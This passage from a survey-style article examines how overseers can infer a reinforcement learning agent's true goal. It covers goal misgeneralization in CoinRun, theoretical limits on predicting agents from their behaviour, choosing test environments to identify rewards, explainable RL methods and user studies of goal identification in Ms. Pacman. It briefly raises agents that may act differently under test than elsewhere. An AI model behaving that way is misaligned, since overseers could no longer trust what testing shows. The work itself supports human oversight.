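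It is also hard to predict which of several goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's more recent maze agents generally followed shape.

#### Why success rates mislead

Counting how often an agent gets the coin is one possible way to measure how much it wants the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training with the coin at the end of each level, then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a simple program that only moves right, jumping or ducking at random, and with two versions of their own ACE agent.

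| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right goal | 71.70% |

The trained agent's 59% success rate is weak evidence that it usually goes for the coin. The program that ignored the coin did almost as well, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

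Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent hit the real coin more often than this, so the coin may have had some effect on its behaviour. Averaging over all levels is a poor test of this, because in many levels an agent with either goal would pass the coin. A better test would use only levels where the agent has to turn back to get the coin.

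The top of the scale is misleading too, because even the agent that was pursuing the coin missed it in more than a quarter of the levels. A success rate depends on both an agent's goal and its ability to achieve it.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that distinguishes agents pursuing a goal from "devices", which follow a fixed rule with no goal. Under their definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its path must be more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a device. They tested this on hand-made paths in a grid. A path leading efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 99% of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

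### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Even an overseer who knew an agent's goal for certain might be unable to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much past behaviour can reveal about decisions in a new environment. It assumes that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The overseer can see the utility and the results of every decision in the training environment, but not the model.

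Something has to connect the hidden model to what the observer sees. Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision there. If $V$ stands for all the variables, $P_d$ for their actual probabilities after decision $d$, and $\widehat{P}_d$ for the agent's beliefs about them, then for every decision

$$\widehat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

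An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whatever the agent's model might be. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Their main theorem covers a change that fixes some variable at a value $z$. To rule out a decision $d'$, the observer needs another decision $d$ whose worst possible result is better than the best possible result of $d'$. When the outcome $Y$ is either a success (1) or a failure (0), and the agent has no other information to go on, the condition is

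$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) - \big[P_{d'}(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d'}(z)\big] > 0$$

The first term counts only the successes of $d$ in cases where the variable already had the value $z$. The bracket counts the successes of $d'$ in such cases, and adds all the cases where the variable had some other value, as if $d'$ would succeed in all of them. The theorem works in both directions. If no pair of decisions meets the condition, then each decision is the best one under some model that fits all the observations.

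#### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, and there are five equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Blood pressure at level $z$? | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Fails | Works |
| 2 | No | Fails | Works |
| 3 | No | Works | Fails |
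| 4 | Yes | Works | Works |
| 5 | No | Fails | Fails |

The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level $z$. Among patients whose blood pressure was already at that level, treatment 1 worked for both types and treatment 0 worked for only one, so it might seem that the system must choose treatment 1.

But the other three types make up 60% of patients, and nobody has seen how either treatment works for them at the new blood pressure. The system could believe that treatment 1 would work for anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anything from 20% to 80%. The worst case for each treatment against the other is

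$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$$

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, and the system would choose treatment 0.

Ruling out treatment 0 would require its rival's lead among patients already at level $z$, here 20% of all patients, to exceed the share of patients not at that level. Predictions are therefore safest when the new situation was already common in training.

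#### How far the limits reach

The limits widen under weaker assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the training environment are only approximately correct, the worst cases in one calculation fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system has learned to pursue a proxy that agrees with the real outcome in at least 90% of successful cases, they are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the outcome, both are −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer learns nothing from past behaviour. The same is true if the system knows that something about the patients has changed but not how.

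Observing the system in several environments narrows the limits. So does knowing something about its causal beliefs.

The theorem concerns what an observer can prove, so it allows every model that fits the data, even though training probably produces some of these far more often than others. Doctors who have watched the system for a year may predict its choices quite well, but they can't show from its record alone that it will never choose treatment 0. A safety case may need that kind of guarantee.

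### Narrowing the goal by choosing the environments

CoinRun also shows that changing the environment can help identify an agent's goal. Moving the coin separated two goals that an observer could not have told apart by watching ordinary levels, however many they watched. Amin and Singh present a general form of this method, in which the observer chooses the environments in which to watch the agent.

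In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, $y$, which lies on one of the shortest routes. Changing the walls shows that $y$ does matter to it. In another maze, where $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$. The observer now knows something about how much the agent values $x$ relative to $y$.

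Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can make any action lead to any state. The observer starts by pairing states and letting the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. An environment can contain many such pairs, so each environment eliminates about half of the candidates for the most rewarding state. The same procedure finds the least rewarding state.

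The observer then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay there for certain, or accept a probability $\alpha$ of going to the worst state and $1 - \alpha$ of going to the best. At the value of $\alpha$ where the agent is indifferent,

$$R(s) = \alpha R_{\min} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\max}$$

Each new environment halves the range in which this value could lie. To find the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the observer needs a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For the 25 squares of the warehouse floor and an accuracy of 0.01, fewer than 20 environments would be enough.

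Real observers can move walls, though they can't make a robot jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. One method chose mazes at random. The other chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The table gives the largest error on any square when the observer could see what the agent would do everywhere in the maze.

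| Mazes observed | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|
| One, best result of many attempts | More than 5 |
| 25 chosen at random | 0.97 |
| 16 chosen to be informative | 0.97 |
| 25 chosen to be informative | 0.27 |

The random mazes stopped helping after a while, probably because they kept testing the same distinctions. An overseer who runs thousands of similar tests may likewise learn little after the first few.

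#### What the method assumes

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, including unfamiliar ones, and has the same reward function in all of them. They also assume that its reward depends only on its state, which excludes the shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell. A trained network doesn't meet these conditions. It may behave badly in an unfamiliar maze by mistake, and an observer who assumes that it is optimal will take the mistake for a preference. The method also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a perfect minimiser of the opposite reward would behave identically in every maze. Finally, the method requires the agent to behave in a test as it would elsewhere, which some agents may not do.

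Choosing the environments still helps under weaker conditions, because an overseer rarely needs a number for every state. It may be enough to distinguish between a few goals that would have very different consequences. The overseer should write down these rival goals before the test and look for a layout in which each would lead to a different action.

Suppose the warehouse robot's charger is in a corner, under a yellow sign. The robot might be heading for the charger, the sign or the corner. Moving only the charger would not distinguish the sign from the corner, just as moving the coin in CoinRun did not distinguish "go right" from "reach the wall". If the overseer puts the charger and the sign in two different places, both away from the corner, one trip can distinguish all three goals. The three places should be about equally far from the start, so that the robot doesn't choose one merely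 because it is close. If the robot wanders about, the test has shown a limit of its abilities but little about its goal.

Even a well-designed test compares only the goals that someone thought of, but an agent's ordinary work can suggest others. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the machine surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, it receives a demonstration of what they wanted, and it aims to keep such surprises few. An overseer can also use surprises to learn about the agent's goal. If the warehouse robot ignores a charger that someone has moved and stops in the empty corner, that one trip is stronger evidence about its goal than the hundreds of successful trips before it.

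## Can explanations built for planners be given for learned policies?

If the warehouse robot stops in the empty corner, the overseer will want to know why it didn't go to the charger. If a symbolic planner controls the robot, a program could answer by planning the trip to the charger and comparing the two routes, or by looking for a fact about the task that the overseer didn't know. Both methods depend on things that a planner has and a deep reinforcement learning agent may lack.

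| What the explanation needs | Symbolic planner | Deep reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words the listener understands | Facts such as "square (2,3) is clear" | Camera pixels or other numbers |
| A model of the actions | Written preconditions, effects and costs | Often none, though there may be a simulator |
| A goal | Written in the problem file | Only the reward function used in training |
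| A near-optimal plan | The planner can search for one | Whatever training produced |
| A short solution to present | A list of actions | A choice of action for every state |

Model reconciliation may find no explanation for a plan that isn't near-optimal. If the robot wastes a step because its training was imperfect, its route isn't optimal even in a perfectly accurate model, so no true explanation can make it look optimal to the listener.

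Planners' solutions can also be hard to present. Baier and colleagues point out that a planner's list of actions can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and that the policies planners compute for Markov decision processes can be as complex as learned ones.

### Concepts and a partial model

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, set out to explain an agent's plan in the user's own words, whatever the agent uses internally. Their method needs only a simulator, or something else it can run to see what an action does, rather than a readable model of the task. The user proposes another plan as a foil, and the method shows that the foil fails or has a higher cost than the agent's plan.

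The user first lists some concepts, such as "the square on the left is clear". For each concept, someone collects examples of states where it is true and states where it is false, and trains a classifier on them. The classifiers can then turn any state into a list of facts, much like a planner's. The method learns only the precondition or cost needed to answer the user's question, and only for states close to the plan and the foil, rather than a complete planning model.

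Suppose the overseer asks why the warehouse robot doesn't move left, and the simulator shows that this move would fail. The method lists every concept that is false in that state, perhaps "the square on the left is clear", "the battery is full" and "the robot is carrying a parcel". It then takes random walks through nearby states and looks for ones where moving left works. If the move works once with a low battery, a full battery can't be a precondition, so the method crosses it off. If only "the square on the left is clear" remains, that is the explanation. If nothing remains, the method reports that the user's list lacks the necessary concept.

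A foil may also work but cost more than the agent's plan. In that case, the method looks for concepts that make the foil's actions expensive. For an action $a$ and a set of concepts, it uses the lowest cost found in any sampled state where all the concepts are true:

$$C_{\text{abs}}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : c_1,\dots,c_k \text{ are true in } s\,\}$$

This is the least the action could cost under those conditions, as far as the samples show. For each step of the foil, the method looks for a small set of concepts, such that these minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan.

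#### Two ways past a skull

The main example is a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character climbs between platforms. The character starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The agent's plan is to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user suggests two other ways to deal with the skull:

- **Walk left, through the skull.** The simulator shows that this fails. The explanation is that moving left requires that there be no skull on the left, and there is one.
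- **Attack the skull, then walk on.** The researchers added the attack to the game for this example. It works, but the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. This one step already costs more than the agent's whole plan, so the explanation can leave out the other steps.

#### How much confidence to attach

Sampling can't prove that a concept is a precondition, because the next sample might contradict it, and the classifiers sometimes make mistakes. The method therefore attaches a probability to each explanation. It assumes that a concept irrelevant to an action is true equally often whether or not the action works. Let $p(c)$ be the share of all states in which concept $c$ is true, and $P_0$ the prior probability that it is a precondition. If the classifier is reliable and finds $c$ true in a state where the action works, the probability becomes

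$$\frac{P_0}{P_0 + p(c)\,(1 - P_0)}$$

With a prior of 50%, one such sample raises the probability to 83% for a concept that is true in 20% of states, but only to 50.3% for one that is true in 99% of states, because the latter would probably have been true anyway.

"No skull on the left" is true in most states. For this foil and two others on the same screen of the game, the correct precondition ended up with a probability only just above 50%. A fourth foil, on a different screen, reached 86%. The method still chose correctly in all four cases because it had eliminated every other candidate. But the reliability of elimination depends on the list of concepts, which the researchers had written themselves and which included the concepts needed to explain the failures.

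The researchers ran a fairer test on two variants of Sokoban. In one, each push costs 10 instead of 1 unless the player has first turned on a switch. In the other, pushing from certain pink squares costs 10. Graduate students who didn't know the research played the games and named concepts they considered relevant. The researchers trained classifiers for 18 concepts in the first game and 32 in the second, and the method found the correct precondition or cost each time. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, which may be hard to match with images from a working warehouse.

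These tests provide little evidence about trained policies, because the researchers produced the foils and the Sokoban plans by playing the games themselves. They trained a network only to make saliency maps for comparison in a user study. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

#### What users learned

In the first user study, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only showed where the foil failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation based on concepts according to the main results, but the number in the appendix is 14, which would not be a statistically significant majority.

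The second study measured understanding by having people play the Sokoban game in which the switch had to be on. If they pushed the box with the switch off, the game restarted and they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map that highlighted the switch. The 23 people who saw the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who saw the map took 134 seconds (p = 0.02). Naming the precondition helped people learn a rule of the game, but the study did not ask them to work out what an agent was trying to do.

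The method also assumes that the agent reasons correctly with the model that the explanation describes. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, the explanation could lead people to trust the agent when they shouldn't. They suggest that the method could still explain why one plan is better than another, regardless of how the agent chose. This narrower use suits a network trained without a model, since the simulator shows what would happen after each action but not how the network chose between them.

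*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction. It argues that earlier explanations based on causal models showed why an action would be good, not why the agent chose it. To get closer to the agent's choice, it trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's recorded actions and takes the reasons from the tree. A separate network predicts a later action that the current one makes possible.

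The researchers added this prediction after analysing 240 explanations people wrote of agents playing StarCraft II. People often mentioned a future action, for example that an agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The prediction serves a similar purpose to the causal links in a planner's explanation. In a study with 90 people, the new explanations did better than two earlier kinds. However, a tree can predict an agent's actions without matching the agent's reasons, and someone also has to supply a causal graph of the task.

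### The listener's beliefs

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends model reconciliation to Markov decision processes, where the listener may be wrong about transition probabilities, rewards, the discount factor or the starting state. It also drops the requirement that the agent know the listener's model.

Their example is another warehouse robot, which sometimes interrupts its deliveries to visit a docking station. A new employee doesn't know that the station both charges the robot and inspects fragile boxes. The robot has a set of messages it could send, such as "fragile boxes need to be inspected". A classifier $\mathcal{L}$, trained on other people's reactions, predicts whether someone who has received a set of messages $M$ will find a given step understandable (1) or not (0). The robot chooses the messages that minimise

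$$\mathcal{C}(M) + \alpha \sum_t \big(1 - \mathcal{L}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, M)\big)$$

The first term is the penalty for sending the messages. The sum counts the steps that would still puzzle the listener, and $\alpha$ sets their weight.

The method explains only the steps the listener has seen. Explaining a whole policy would mean justifying the robot's choices in situations that may never arise, such as after an unlikely slip. Limiting the explanation to observed behaviour is one way to keep it manageable when the solution is long.

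The researchers tested the classifier on 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded seven who found nothing puzzling in the first run they watched. For the other 38, the classifier predicted which steps they would understand with a cross-validated score of 0.935. It also predicted that the message about inspecting fragile boxes would be enough by itself, because people would infer that the robot was carrying one. Model reconciliation with written models would have required a second message saying so.

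The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If people understood most steps, a classifier that always predicted "understandable" could also do well. The robot followed an optimal policy computed from a written model, so the study shows how to do without a model of the listener but still relies on a model of the robot's task.

#### Changing the task until the surprise disappears

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) did use trained agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*. Their method looks for a change to the task that would make a newly trained agent behave as the observer expected. The change indicates what the observer may have misunderstood.

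In one example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes to a fuel station first. The method removes the walls from its model of the task and trains the taxi again. The retrained taxi still goes to the fuel station, so the walls don't explain the surprise. The method then removes the need for fuel. This time the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the observer was probably unaware that the taxi needed fuel.

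The search for an explanation tries single changes before combinations and stops at the smallest change that works. This takes a lot of computation because each change requires more training. To save time, the researchers reused what an agent had already learned and tested groups of changes together. In one task, the fastest version took less than a seventh as long as the full search. The new agent matched 84% of the expected actions in its worst single-agent task.

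The tests covered 12 environments and several learning algorithms, but the observers were simulated. The researchers gave each observer an incomplete description of the task, computed what it would expect, and measured how closely the new agent matched those expectations. A close match doesn't establish that the change corresponded to the observer's actual mistake. For example, starting the taxi with a full tank might also send it straight to the passenger. An observer who knew about fuel but thought the tank was full would learn nothing from hearing that taxis need fuel.

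The method explains what training on a given task produces, which may differ from what an existing network does. Suppose someone moves the warehouse robot's charger, and the robot goes to the empty corner where the charger used to be. A robot retrained on the new layout would go to the charger, as the overseer expected, without any further change to the task. The method would find no mistaken belief to correct, because the overseer was right about the task and the old network had learned the wrong goal.

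#### Treating the listener as a copy of the agent

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, take a different approach to the listener's unknown model. They assume that the observer's model has the same structure as the agent's but assigns different probabilities. The agent can then estimate how each action would change the observer's beliefs about its policy $\pi$. To make its behaviour more legible, it adds a bonus for actions that would reveal the policy:

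$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi,s,a) = Q(\pi,s,a) + \alpha \log P_H(\pi \mid s,a)$$

Here $P_H$ is the probability the observer would assign to the policy after seeing the action. Persiani and Hellström tested this on agents trained to walk through tunnels while stepping on squares of a particular colour. With $\alpha = 0.5$, legibility rose by 46% and the success rate fell from 99% to 96%. With $\alpha = 5$, legibility rose by 70%, but the success rate fell to 87%.

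The same model can choose an explanation by highlighting the squares that would make the observer most confident of the right policy. In two sample tunnels, the agent highlighted obstacles and squares of its own colour. Persiani and Hellström call these results preliminary and report no measurements of them. They had tested an earlier version with people, but that version explained the plans of a symbolic planner. The paper's latest references are from 2022, so the work is probably older than the paper's date suggests.

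The copied model also assumes that a person would interpret a highlighted picture much as the network does. The Sokoban study gives reason to doubt this, since people who saw a highlighted switch took three times as long to finish as people who read that the switch had to be on.

### Foils for a learned policy

A user's foil is often incomplete. With a symbolic planner, one can turn it into a constraint and plan again. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) adjust the learned policy instead. In their example, an agent has to cross a grid with traps, a monster and a forest. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up.

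The method gives extra value to the actions in the question and adds this to the agent's own estimates:

$$Q_{\text{foil}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{learned}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{question}}(s,a)$$

Near the agent's current position, the added value is large enough to make the agent prefer the user's suggestion. It shrinks with distance $d$ in proportion to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, so the agent gradually returns to its learned policy. The method simulates both policies with a model of the task, which it can learn separately if the agent doesn't have one. Classifiers turn the simulated results into outcomes such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the outcomes that differ.

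The researchers showed sample explanations to 82 people, who preferred explanations of a policy to explanations of a single action, and detailed explanations to brief ones. The researchers did not test whether the explanations improved understanding, and they left trials on complex tasks for future work.

#### Comparisons of trajectories in 2025

Language models have since made such comparisons easier to request. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, describe a system in which one language model selects a tool to answer the user's question and others write code, check it or explain the results. The system accepts three kinds of foil: a particular action, a general style of behaviour such as "more conservative", or an entirely different policy. For a style of behaviour, it adjusts the agent's actions $a_t$ by a factor $\alpha$:

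$$a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a'_{t-1})$$

A value below 1 makes the actions change more gradually, and a value above 1 makes them change more sharply.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks and has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. After one change of target, the water level in the first of these tanks briefly moved the wrong way, and a user asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. In the simulation, this would correct the first tank but worsen a similar problem in the second and make control worse overall. The answer is useful because it identifies a side effect the user might not have expected.

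With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right tool for 97.5% of 90 sample questions, and newer language models would probably do at least as well. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without a user study. One explanation was that the agent had focused on the second tank first, because the error there fell first. But the connections between the tanks could make the errors fall in that order whatever the agent's priorities were.

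Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, deal with the lack of a near-optimal plan by searching an agent's recorded behaviour for a good one. They rank trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) by the average importance of their steps:

$$I(s,a) = \Big[\max_{b} Q(s,b) - \min_{b} Q(s,b)\Big] \times \left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

The first factor measures how much the choice of action matters in state $s$. The second compares the expected return from that state, $V(s)$, with the value of the final state, as a rough measure of progress towards the goal. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the five highest-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 when the ranking used both factors, compared with 117 when it used only the first.

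To explain the best of these trajectories, the method goes back to each step, forbids the action the agent took, and lets the policy continue from a different one. In the landing game, every alternative earned less reward. But this comparison favors the original trajectory, because the method chose it partly for its good result. An overseer is more likely to ask about a trajectory that looks odd or went badly. The researchers also found the ranking less informative for a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are nearly all alike.

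#### When the comparison is unfair to the foil

A planner looks for the best way to complete a foil, while a learned policy completes it with whatever it would do next, which could be much worse. Suppose the overseer asks why the warehouse robot doesn't go round the right-hand side of the floor, where it has hardly ever been. The simulated robot might wander there, making the foil look slow even if a competent robot could finish it quickly. The explanation would be accurate about what this robot would do but misleading about the route.

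Training the robot to carry out the foil would make the comparison fairer but require more computation. Researchers can also build agents that already plan part of their behaviour. Saulières lists three studies in which a symbolic planner chooses the main steps and separate learned policies carry them out. An overseer can read the main steps as a short plan, but this doesn't help explain a network already trained in the usual way.

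### Where the goal in the explanation comes from

Baier and colleagues argue that, in principle, no explanation method is limited to planning, reinforcement learning or robotics. They attribute the differences between these fields to the information available and the problems researchers consider urgent. For vocabulary, action models and foils, the attempts described here largely support this view. With a simulator, labelled examples and enough computation, researchers could reconstruct enough of a planner's model to answer particular questions.

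The overview also finds that very little work has applied model reconciliation to reinforcement learning. The 2019 study tested people's reactions, but to a policy computed from a written model. The 2022 study used trained agents and had no human observers. Neither shows that correcting the beliefs of a person puzzled by a trained network would help them understand it better.

Goals are harder to supply than the other missing parts. Explanations from all of these methods can include a goal or a reward, but none of the methods infers it from the agent.

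| Method | Where its account of the goal comes from |
|---|---|
| *Bridging the Gap* | Goal states specified in advance |
| *Distal Explanations* | Reward variables in a causal graph |
| *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* | Rewards in the robot's written model |
| *Model Transforms* | The reward function used to train the agent again |
| *Expected consequences* | Outcomes that a designer labels good or bad |
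| *TalkToAgent* | The code of the reward function |
| *Know your Trajectory* | The agent's estimates of future reward |
| *The Mirror Agent Model* | The colour that each policy was trained to prefer |

The estimates in *Know your Trajectory* come from the trained agent, but they are estimates of the reward the designer chose. They can also predict behaviour poorly, as the critic in CoinRun did. Reading a plan from a network's memory wouldn't establish the agent's goal either.

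These methods can therefore explain why a policy suits a stated goal without showing that the policy pursues that goal. In an ordinary CoinRun level, a user might ask why the agent doesn't stop halfway. A simulation would show that stopping earns nothing and continuing earns 10 points for the coin. The comparison is correct, but the user would probably conclude that the agent is trying to get the coin, which is wrong if it is only trying to go right.

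An overseer can learn more from the same tools by comparing the agent's path with a foil under several possible rewards. Suppose someone moves the warehouse robot's charger from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, and the robot still goes to the top-left corner and stays there. The table gives the return for each route if the robot earns 100 points for reaching its goal and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Assumed goal | Robot's route to the empty corner | Foil, going to the charger |
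|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | 0 | 90 |
| Reach the top-left corner | 59 | 0 |

Judged only by the reward function used in training, the foil is better and the robot's behaviour looks like a mistake. With a symbolic planner, the sensible response would be to switch to the better plan, but with a learned agent the overseer should also check whether some other goal would make the agent's route better, as the corner does here.

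## Do people identify an agent's goal correctly from explanations?

Comparing routes under several possible goals helps an overseer only if they draw the right conclusion. Few user studies of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) have tested whether people can do this. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue different goals in the same game, showed people explanations of the agents' behaviour, and asked which goal each agent had.

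### Four agents in one game

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with its own reward function.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill or blue ghost |
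| Survive | +0.5 for each time step survived |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They chose the last goal to see whether people could recognise an aim that seems irrational.

The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed one moment in the game with an explanation of what an agent would do there, and the participant chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each of the 20 moments appeared with all four agents, so participants couldn't identify the goal from the game screen alone. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

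| Explanation | What the participant saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

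The two explanations that covered the agent's future did best. This makes sense because a single action usually fits several goals. An agent might move towards an energy pill to get the pill or to protect itself from the ghosts, and only its later moves would show which.

The reward forecast was less useful than its average accuracy suggests. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because only its forecast showed negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

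The video was therefore the only explanation that clearly beat guessing for every goal. It was also the only one that showed an agent playing, so participants could work out the goal from its behaviour. No group simply watched the agents play, so it is hard to say how much the choice of clip helped. Clips from training would also mislead the overseer of the warehouse robot. If someone moved the charger and the robot headed for the empty corner, the most similar clip would probably show it arriving at a charger there.

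### Which goals people confused

Even with the video, people confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, people chose pills and ghosts 46 times and dots 41 times. When it was trying to lose a life, they chose correctly 45 times, but chose pills and ghosts 28 times and survival 21 times. Accuracy was highest for pills and ghosts, at 69.3%, though this may be partly because people chose that answer so readily.

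When given the description of the next action, people identified survival more accurately than any other goal, at 46.5%. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers across all goals, so they would have been right about it fairly often even if they couldn't tell the goals apart. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than believe it is trying to lose a life.

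People shown the saliency maps did no better than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, the most common answer, given 37 times, was that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues explain that these maps work only if the network relies on the features that people think matter for a given goal. A highlighted ghost, for instance, could mean that the agent is chasing it, avoiding it or trying to get caught.

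### Confidence and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in each answer. After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. The table combines "confident" and "very confident" ratings.

| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Accuracy of confident answers | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
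| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

For the video, accuracy rose from 49% for neutral answers to 60% for very confident ones. For the sentence about the next action, very confident answers were the least accurate, at 21%. People felt they understood this sentence almost as well as the video, although it led to about half as many correct answers. They probably did understand it, but it contained little information about the goal.

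People's preferences can be just as misleading. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries of an agent's behaviour with video highlights. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summaries. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents shown in short videos, neither kind of summary gave a statistically significant advantage. The main result for the explanations of Montezuma's Revenge was also about preferences.

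Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more questions correctly with the new explanations and rated them more highly. But a researcher who collects only ratings cannot know whether performance also improved.

### What counts as the right answer

Towers and colleagues treated the reward function used to train each agent as its goal. The study therefore measured whether people could identify what an agent was trained to do rather than the goal it actually pursued. The researchers saw the agents sometimes play suboptimally, which could have made their goals harder to recognise.

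An earlier study shows that even in Pacman, an agent's priorities can differ from what its rewards suggest. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify what several agents prioritized. One Pacman agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many. The researchers therefore determined the correct answers by studying each agent's actions and value estimates over several full games.

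Their explanations split the agent's estimate of future reward into parts, one for each source of reward $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

A bar chart of these parts might show that an agent changed lanes mainly because it expected a reward for changing lanes. The charts helped people identify the agents' priorities more than a selection of important moments from the agents' play did. But a designer has to build the parts into the agent before training, and each part corresponds to something the designer chose to reward, so a chart for CoinRun would have no bar for "go right".

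The goal-identification study's questions also limit its findings. Each question offered only four options, always including the right one, and participants couldn't answer "none of these" or "I can't tell". Each also concerned a single moment, when several goals might lead to the same play. Nobody calculated how well an ideal observer would have done, so 53% might be further from the best possible score in some cases than in others. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the instructions confusing and that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction.

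### Why predicting the next action is a different test

Researchers have more often tested explanations by asking people to predict an agent's next action than to identify its goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tests with right and wrong answers instead of ratings, and compare several kinds. Predicting the next action is easy to score and works in most environments, but the answer may be easy to guess. Predicting one action also reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal.

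In the Ms. Pacman study, anyone who read the sentence about the agent's next action could have predicted that action perfectly, but readers identified the goal only 28.7% of the time. Conversely, an overseer may know that the warehouse robot is going to the charger without knowing which of the fifteen shortest routes it will take.

Researchers still use the next-action test. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from Ms. Pacman along with a decision tree (a set of if-then rules for choosing actions) and had to work out which action the tree would give. Someone could do this perfectly by following the rules, without considering the agent's goal.

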